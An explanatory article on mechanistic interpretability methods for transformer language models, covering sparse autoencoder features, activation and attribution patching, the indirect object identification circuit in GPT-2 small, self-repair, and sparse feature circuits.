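# Linking sparse features to attention heads and circuits to explain specific model behaviours

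## Features, attention heads and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, based on its weights and activations. Researchers might ask, for example, why a language model cited a source after one sentence but not after the next. They commonly answer by identifying either features or components. Features are patterns in the model's activations that a small helper network has learned to pick out and that people can often label, such as "citation formatting". Components are the parts of the model whose disturbance changes the behaviour. Researchers have developed a family of methods to connect the two, because neither list alone shows both which components are involved and what they compute.

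### One token through a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each with several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). For example, given the made-up prompt "as first reported by Smith (", the model has to predict what follows the opening bracket, and a year is a good guess.

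The model first looks up a vector for each token. This is the initial value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every attention head and MLP layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, layer 3's output remains available to a head in layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative.

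The starting vector at the opening bracket holds information about the bracket but not about the words before it. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any information from "Smith" must come through them. This movement has two separable parts, each with its own matrix.

The query-key (QK) path sets where the head attends. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, the weight that the head puts on position $j$ is

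$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

$W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each candidate position into a key. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$. The softmax converts the scores for the current and all earlier positions into positive weights that add up to one. The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either position's vector when the other is held fixed.

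The output-value (OV) path sets what the head copies from the positions it attends to:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

$W_V$ projects the source vector down to a value vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and $W_O$ projects the result back up to the width of the residual stream. A head therefore copies only a small part of the information at the source. In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "Smith" and copy to the bracket the information that it is a surname, but not how it is spelled.

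Because the two paths are separate, researchers can analyse a model with its attention weights held fixed, and much later work depends on this method. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice, recording every head's attention weights in the first run and fixing them at those values in the second. Each head is then a linear function of the residual stream, and in a model made only of attention heads, the whole output is a linear function of the input tokens. Linear functions are easy to take apart because each part of the input contributes separately to the output, and the contributions add up. But an analysis with frozen attention takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain them.

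After the heads comes the MLP layer, which works on one position at a time:

$$m(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x) .$$

Here $g$ is a non-linear function applied to each number separately, such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The outputs of $g$ are the neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Freezing attention does not make $g$ linear. The effect of two inputs together can still differ from the sum of their separate effects, so the chain of linear sums breaks at every MLP layer. An analyst cannot simply skip these layers, because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

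When the last layer has added its output, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and a last softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out:

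$$\text{logits} = W_U\, x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\, h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} W_U\, m .$$

An analyst can therefore compute how much each head and each MLP layer adds directly to the logit for a year. This calculation omits indirect effects, so a head that only provides input to a later head appears to contribute nothing, even if the prediction fails without it.

However, transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, and the scaling factor depends on the vector itself. Ferrando and colleagues note that the operation is linear up to a constant when the factor is held fixed, so the sums above hold for one given text at its recorded scale.

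### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons look like natural units of explanation because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are not natural units in this sense, because one could rotate the stream, and all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

In practice, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation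 to work such as a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, in which individual neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

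The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for very many that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in tiny networks trained to store five properties in two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present together, the network kept only the two most important. When each was rarely present, it represented more than two, with some interference between them.

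Superposition works so long as properties that interfere with each other are rarely present together, which is why it matters that each property is rare. For example, five directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, can represent five properties. If one property is present with value 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1, along the two neighbouring directions 0.31, and along the other two −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, leaves 0.69 for the property that is present and zero for the others. If two properties whose directions are not neighbours are both present with value 1, the same procedure gives zero for both of them and 0.31 for the absent property whose direction lies between them.

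Polysemanticity and superposition are nonetheless different. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as requiring that directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each property to a stated accuracy. Directions at right angles do not overlap, but they still produce polysemantic neurons if they are rotated away from the neuron axes. Training can also favour polysemantic neurons for reasons unrelated to crowding. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four properties that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one property, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7.

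The same group had tried to train models without superposition, going as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and the neurons that resulted were still not cleanly interpretable. They turned instead to finding better units in a model after its training. (How unreadable neurons really are remains in dispute.)

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Its input $x$ is an activation vector at one token, which may come from the residual stream, from an MLP layer or from the attention heads. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

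$$f(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

and the decoder rebuilds the input as

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each $i$ is one *feature*, which many papers call a latent. The number $f_i(x)$ is its activation on the token, and the vector $d_i$ is the direction it writes. $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned weights and biases. In work on superposition, "feature" also means any property the network itself represents. It is an open question in each case whether a dictionary's features match those properties.

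Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, so that most features are zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The directions $d_i$ have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty towards zero by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

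The dictionary is usually larger than the vector it decomposes. Bricken and colleagues took an MLP layer with 512 neurons, trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They mostly analysed one with 4,096. They chose SAEs over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because a powerful enough algorithm might find structure that the model cannot use, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

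The loss leads to two limits. First, reconstruction is never perfect, and the leftover $x - \hat{x}$ may contain something the behaviour depends on, so methods that build graphs of features have to include it as an unexplained input, called an *error node*. Second, neither term of the loss depends on what the model does next, so an SAE learns features that describe an activation sparsely, whether or not later layers use them. A low loss also does not establish that the features are good. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success comparable to test loss and found none that satisfied them.

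### How a feature gets its label

An SAE's features have numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. When there are thousands of features, a language model does this instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure from Bills and colleagues in which a model is given text samples where the feature activates and writes a description of the feature. The model then predicts, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on other samples. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

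The first five features in one of their dictionaries, taken in arbitrary order, give an idea of the quality:

| Label written by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| instances of the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| the number "5", with weaker activation for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
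| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

All five labels sound plausible, but the second has no predictive value. On average, SAE features scored well above neurons, random directions and two older decomposition methods in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well there, or that late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the labelling model never sees.

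One of the features they studied by hand shows the difference between when a feature is active and what the model uses it for. It activates mostly on apostrophes, so a label based on the activating text would be "apostrophe". When they removed the feature from the residual stream, the token whose logit fell most was "s", as in "let's". Similarly, a feature labelled "citation formatting" could detect citations already in the text, activate just before the model writes a new one, or do both.

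Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from being present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. They warn that a network may not use a feature even if the feature can be described well in words. They also report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs in an explanation of behaviour.

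### What "circuit" means

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. Its nodes are neurons or directions in a layer, and its edges are the weights between nodes in adjacent layers. In InceptionV1, they traced a car detector back to detectors for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Because they understood what the nodes represented, they could also interpret the weights between them.

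With transformers the word came to cover subgraphs of whole components. The best-known example is the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Suppose a text contains "Smith 1998" and later "Smith" again. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, and so writes at "1998" the information that "Smith" came just before. In the second layer, the query at the later "Smith" matches that information in the key at "1998". The second head attends there and copies "1998", which raises the logit for that token. The circuit consists of two heads and one connection, from the output of the first to the key of the second. (The same paper also uses "circuit" for the QK and OV matrices inside a single head.)

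Here the list of heads comes close to a full explanation, because a model this small has little besides token identities for its heads to carry. In a larger model, heads also carry what the MLP layers have computed. A *component map*, a list of the heads and MLP layers that matter for a behaviour, doesn't show what that information is. A *feature circuit* is meant to show it by using features as nodes, as in the original definition, and measured influences between them as edges. These edges are harder to obtain than in the image classifier, because the residual stream connects every layer to every later one, so influence can skip layers, and because influence between tokens passes through attention weights that change with each text.

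### The links an explanation needs

Suppose a researcher has found a feature labelled "citation formatting" that is active at the opening bracket, and six attention heads that change whether a year follows when they are disturbed. The label gives the researcher some idea of what the model represents there, but the researcher still doesn't know whether the feature arose from the bracket itself or from earlier text, or whether the prediction depended on it. The heads are where some of the computation happens, but one of them could be carrying the author's name, the genre of the document or the fact that earlier sentences had citations, and each of these would make a different explanation.

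Researchers linking features to model components usually start by mapping which components affect the output. They do this with *activation patching*, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. They then score individual features by how much each one raises the logit of the citation marker above the logits of its rivals. Tracing a high-scoring feature back to its causes in earlier layers soon leads to an MLP layer, where linear sums no longer apply. One way to handle this nonlinearity is to use a *transcoder*, a sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

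Other causes lie at other tokens, and some attention head must have carried their influence across. With the attention weights held fixed, the OV path is linear, so researchers can calculate what share of the influence between two features went through each head. This doesn't explain why the head attended from the bracket to that token. The QK score is bilinear in the residual streams at the two tokens. If each stream is written as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one at the bracket and one at the earlier token, plus terms from the dictionaries' reconstruction error. The features in the pairs that contribute most have their own causes in earlier layers, which researchers then have to trace.

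## Finding the heads and MLP layers behind a behaviour

A component map starts from a pair of prompts. The model shows the behaviour on the *clean* prompt but not on the *corrupted* one, and the two are otherwise as similar as the researcher can make them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known example. It studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The corrupted prompt has three unrelated names in the same sentence, which leaves the grammar intact but gives the model no reason to prefer any one name.

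The corrupted prompt determines what the map can show. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". This swap finds components that deal with who the person is, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because the model needs those equally for both prompts. In the citation example, swapping Smith for another author would reveal little about why the model writes a year at all, since it would probably write one either way.

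Researchers also need a metric. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used the *logit difference*, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this metric to probability because a component that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, and each component's direct contribution adds to the total. With probability, adding 2 to a logit can produce a rise of 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value. However, a patch that only damages the model can also raise the logit difference, by lowering the logit of a wrong answer that the corrupted run strongly favoured, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also checking the two logits separately.

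### Activation patching in two directions

To patch a head, the researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. They then rerun one prompt, replace that head's output with the stored value from the other prompt, let the later layers recompute, and measure the new logit difference. In an exploratory study, the researcher repeats this for every head and MLP layer.

The patch can go in either direction. *Restoring* (also called denoising) inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. *Corrupting* (noising) inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the behaviour needs the clean one. To compare tasks, researchers divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs. With $D$ for the logit difference,

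$$s_{\text{restore}} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad s_{\text{corrupt}} = \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{broken}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $D_{\text{restored}}$ comes from the corrupted run with one clean activation, and $D_{\text{broken}}$ from the clean run with one corrupted activation.

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, a gap of 4.0. Restoring one head raises the logit difference in the corrupted run from −1.0 to 0.2, so the head's restoring score is 1.2 / 4.0 = 0.30. Corrupting the same head lowers the logit difference in the clean run from 3.0 to 2.6, so its corrupting score is 0.4 / 4.0 = 0.10. Both scores are correct. They differ because the head does more in the corrupted run, where little else supports the right answer,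 than in the clean run, where other components can partly make up for its loss.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can give opposite results when several conditions must hold together. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit for "Prize" only if both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Corrupting the head's output breaks the prediction, but restoring it has no effect because the second word is still random. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the whole behaviour, so a researcher who only restores would find the neuron and miss the head. If instead either of two components is sufficient, restoring finds both, while corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller,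 2024) identifies this second case as a general weakness of testing causes by removing them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found both arrangements among the connections GPT-2 small uses for IOI.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how far apart the two directions are. The unnormalised corrupting effect equals the restoring effect plus an interaction term:

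$$I = D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{broken}} + D_{\text{corrupted}} .$$

For the invented head, $I$ = 3.0 − 0.2 − 2.6 − 1.0 = −0.8, and 0.4 = 1.2 − 0.8 as expected. A negative $I$ means that other parts of the clean run substitute for the head, and a positive $I$ means that the head depends on them, as in the Nobel example. The term shrinks when the two prompts are very similar. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On IOI, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three random ones. With random names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. A list of important heads is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the direction and the corrupted prompt used to produce it.

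Some researchers *ablate* a component, which requires no second prompt. They replace its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Either replacement can put the model in a state that no real text would produce, which is a common argument for patching between prompts.

### Path patching and automated search

A patch on one head affects everything downstream, so the score mixes the head's direct effect on the output with its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues separated these with *path patching*, which measures the influence of one sender on one receiver:

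1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Rerun the clean prompt with the sender head at its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values. The MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

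The change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers, because the frozen heads cannot pass it along. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the patch measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. The receiver can also be just the query, key or value input of a later head, which shows whether the sender changes where that head attends or what it copies. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths.

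Following the important paths back from the output by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and replaces the value on each incoming connection in turn with its corrupted value. If the output changes by less than a threshold set by the researcher, ACDC removes the connection permanently. It then does the same for the components that still have a connection to the output, and so on back to the input. The remaining components and connections form a subgraph. The search needs a run of the model for each connection it tests, and it misses the same effects as other methods that corrupt one thing at a time.

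### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If a component has activation $a$ in the run being patched and $a'$ in the other run, and $D(a)$ is the logit difference as a function of that activation, then

$$D(a') - D(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a D(a) \cdot (a' - a).$$

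The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the activation starts to move, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to $a'$. One backward pass computes the gradient for every component. The method therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, however many components there are, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field. By contrast, exact patching of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts.

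For whole heads, this saving is often convenient but not necessary. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, patched every head of Llama-3.1-8B exactly, and their slowest task took 97 minutes. The gradient matters more when the candidates are individual neurons, connections between components or the features of a large dictionary, because there are many more of them.

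The linear estimate used in attribution patching goes wrong when the output doesn't change at a constant rate, as can easily happen in attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head chooses between two tokens and scores "Mary" 6 points above "John", which gives "Mary" 99.8% of the attention. A patch lowers the score difference by 8 points, to −2, and the weight on "Mary" falls to 12%. The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 2 percentage points. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this saturation is one reason attribution patching misses important components. They corrected for it by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. The other reason they found is that a component's positive and negative effects can nearly cancel, so a small error in either makes a large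 relative difference to the total.

The errors are large enough to matter. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a share of the range of true effects. It was 7% in the best case, 18% for IOI in GPT-2 small and 69% in the worst case. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the patch, and the curvature at the patched component itself was almost useless for predicting it. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term for the whole network,

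$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $D$. It costs one extra backward pass for each component corrected, and it reduced the IOI error in GPT-2 small from 18% to 12%, or to 3% when they split the patch into five smaller steps. On the same task in Pythia-410M, however, the single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for the approximation. Five steps brought it down to 18%.

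For connections, the agreement was worse still. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that gradient scores explained only about 27% of the variation in exact scores and tended to overstate effects about twofold. The method still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, a task that depends on the order of the scores and not on their exact size. The error can also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error in GPT-2, and uses exact patches on a small number of components to correct the estimates for the others. A sensible procedure is to screen with gradients and then patch the shortlist exactly, although this cannot recover a component that the gradients wrongly excluded.

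### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small and arrived at 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | How they found it | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | direct effect on the logits | attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | direct effect on the logits | copy names with the opposite sign, lowering their logits |
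| S-Inhibition | 4 | effect on the Name Movers' queries | steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | effect on the S-Inhibition heads' values and keys | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | effect on the S-Inhibition heads' values and keys | attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| Previous Token | 2 | effect on the Induction heads' keys | mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
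| Backup Name Mover | 8 | direct effect on the logits once the Name Movers are gone | take over the copying |

They began by path patching every head to the final residual stream at the last token. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero) caused the large drops in logit difference. These heads attended mainly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the researchers took the residual stream at a name early in the model and passed it through each head's OV matrix and then the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Corrupting two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference, and the researchers guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident.

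That did not explain why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching to their queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Corrupting the path from these heads to the queries made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John". The four heads attend from the last token to the second "John", so they could be passing on the name, its position or both.

Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by replacing the four heads' outputs with those from altered sentences, in which the repeated name or its position had changed. The resulting logit difference was roughly $2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$, where $P$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1 if the name is right, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The heads mostly convey where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser extent, which name it is.

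The S-Inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so the position information had to come from elsewhere. Path patching to their values led to the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. The Induction heads work with Previous Token heads, as in the two-layer induction circuit, but here the S-Inhibition heads use the Induction heads' output as a pointer to a position rather than as a prediction of the next word. Attribution patching can miss heads like 4.11, one of the Previous Token heads. In Zhang and Wang's test, 4.11 ranked 7th among all heads by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching's gradient estimate, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold.

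Wang and colleagues left only the 26 heads working normally and replaced the outputs of the other heads with their averages on sentences with three random names. The model kept 87% of its logit difference, although researchers dispute how to interpret such scores. Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, the model preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admit that one could have thought of this test without the circuit, but the result supports their account of duplicate detection.

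### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers by accident. To check that they had found every Name Mover, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the right name. This is *self-repair*, in which later components change their output when an earlier one is missing and make up for part of the loss.

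*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect on the same task. Ablating the three Name Movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. Ablating the eight backups as well caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, because it switches off random parts of the network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found attention layers compensating for each other in models trained without dropout. The effect also occurs without a carefully built prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, patched single heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers.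 The repair was usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from the Hydra study, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible.

Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a damaged one, can reverse a ranking of heads. *Slaying the Hydra* scored the IOI heads by corrupting them, and the backup heads scored 0.74 while the Name Movers scored 0.14. It then held later components at their values from the clean run so that they couldn't compensate, and the Name Movers scored 1.16 while the backups scored 0.60. A low score therefore doesn't show that a head is irrelevant, because the model may have a substitute for it.

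Backup heads are harder to find, because a fully dormant backup looks the same as an irrelevant head while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage to the model but gave a figure of about 40%, so the result depends on removing the main heads. The researcher must therefore know the main heads in advance.

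It is less clear whether allowing for such interactions improves component maps in general. In *Slaying the Hydra*, holding all later heads fixed during the search produced worse circuits for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. With a single configuration per model, the paper's new search method, which scores heads in groups, did about as well on average as patching heads one at a time.

### What a component map leaves out

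Patching replaces a head's entire output at a position, so the score does not identify which part of that output the later layers used. Path patching narrows down where the information goes, but it also replaces the whole output vector.

Wang and colleagues could say what the Name Movers write because the answer was a word, which the unembedding can read directly. For the S-Inhibition heads they had to guess that position and name mattered and then build sentences to test the guess. These tests showed that the position information is probably relative and not absolute, but not how the model represents it. (Researchers have since used features to revise parts of this account.)

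The circuit has no nodes for the MLP layers, which is a larger gap. The model could still do the task after any one MLP layer except the first was ablated, but it failed when all the MLP layers after the first were ablated together. Path patching lets signals pass through the MLP layers, but without nodes for them, the circuit doesn't show what they add to the information that the heads exchange.

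The class names don't fill this gap either, because they describe what heads did on one kind of sentence in one model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about a billion parameters on IOI and reports that they differ in which heads are important and in which type of attention pattern carries the signal. To explain what a head contributes in a new model, a researcher has to examine what the head reads from the residual stream and what it writes back.

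## Scoring individual features by their effect on the output

Researchers can find which part of a head's output the later layers use by writing the output as a sum of features and patching the features one at a time. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this throughout a model. They studied Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Gemma-2-2B (26 layers). Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are".

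### Features and errors as nodes

The method needs an SAE at every place where the researcher wants nodes. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained a separate SAE for the token embeddings, each attention layer's output, each MLP layer's output and the residual stream after each layer. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. For Gemma, they used the SAEs with 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection.

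An SAE approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i(x)$. Adding the reconstruction error makes the sum exact, so replacing $x$ with this sum leaves the model's output unchanged. The researcher can then change one $f_i$ and leave the others alone. Each feature at each token position becomes a node in the model's computation, and each error vector becomes a single node.

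Leaving out the errors would mean studying a worse model. The Pythia SAEs explained between 83% and 99% of the variance of their activations, but replacing the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction still raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer.

### The indirect effect of a feature

As with whole heads, the researcher starts from a pair of prompts and a metric. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric $D$ is $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. This equals the logit difference, since the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. Let $a$ be a node's value on the first prompt and $a'$ its value on the second. The node's *indirect effect* is the change in $D$ when the model runs on the first prompt with this one node set to $a'$:

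$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = D(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - D(x).$$

The name comes from causal mediation analysis and refers to the part of the effect of swapping the prompts that passes through the node.

There are too many features to patch each one exactly. With attribution patching, the estimate for a feature has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i \approx (f_i' - f_i)\;\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x D\big).$$

The first factor is how much the feature's activation differs between the prompts, and the second is how much $D$ changes per unit of activation. For example, if a "plural noun" feature has activation 0 on "teacher" and 4 on "teachers", and each unit adds 0.3 to $D$, its score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A feature for school vocabulary with activation 5 on both words scores zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. The choice of prompts therefore limits a list of features just as it limits a list of heads.

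The activation is the sum of the features' contributions and the error, so the estimates for all the features at one place, plus the estimate for the error, add up to the attribution patching estimate for the entire activation. The method therefore divides a component's score among the features it writes and the error.

### Integrated gradients

This linear estimate can fail for features as it does for heads. Suppose the plural feature has no effect on a later neuron until the feature's activation exceeds 3, and $D$ then rises by 1 for each further unit of activation. Moving the feature from 0 to 4 raises $D$ by 1, but attribution patching gives the feature a score of zero because the gradient at 0 is zero.

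*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over several points between the two values:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla D\Big|_{\,a' + \frac{k}{N}(a - a')} .$$

Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$. In the invented example, the ten points run from 4 down to 0.4 in steps of 0.4. The gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, close to the true value of 1. With more steps, the estimate approaches the exact effect of patching that node.

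The extra accuracy takes more time. Moving a node to an intermediate value changes everything after it, so the researcher cannot process a node and its downstream nodes in the same pass. The added time grows with $N$ and the depth of the model.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact patching on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, and they used it for their main results. But it does not help with self-repair, because it still changes one node at a time.

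For behaviours with no natural second prompt, the method ablates each node by setting $a'$ to zero.

### From scores to a circuit

To build a circuit, the researcher averages each node's score over many prompts and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. The circuit therefore also includes features that push the model towards the wrong verb.

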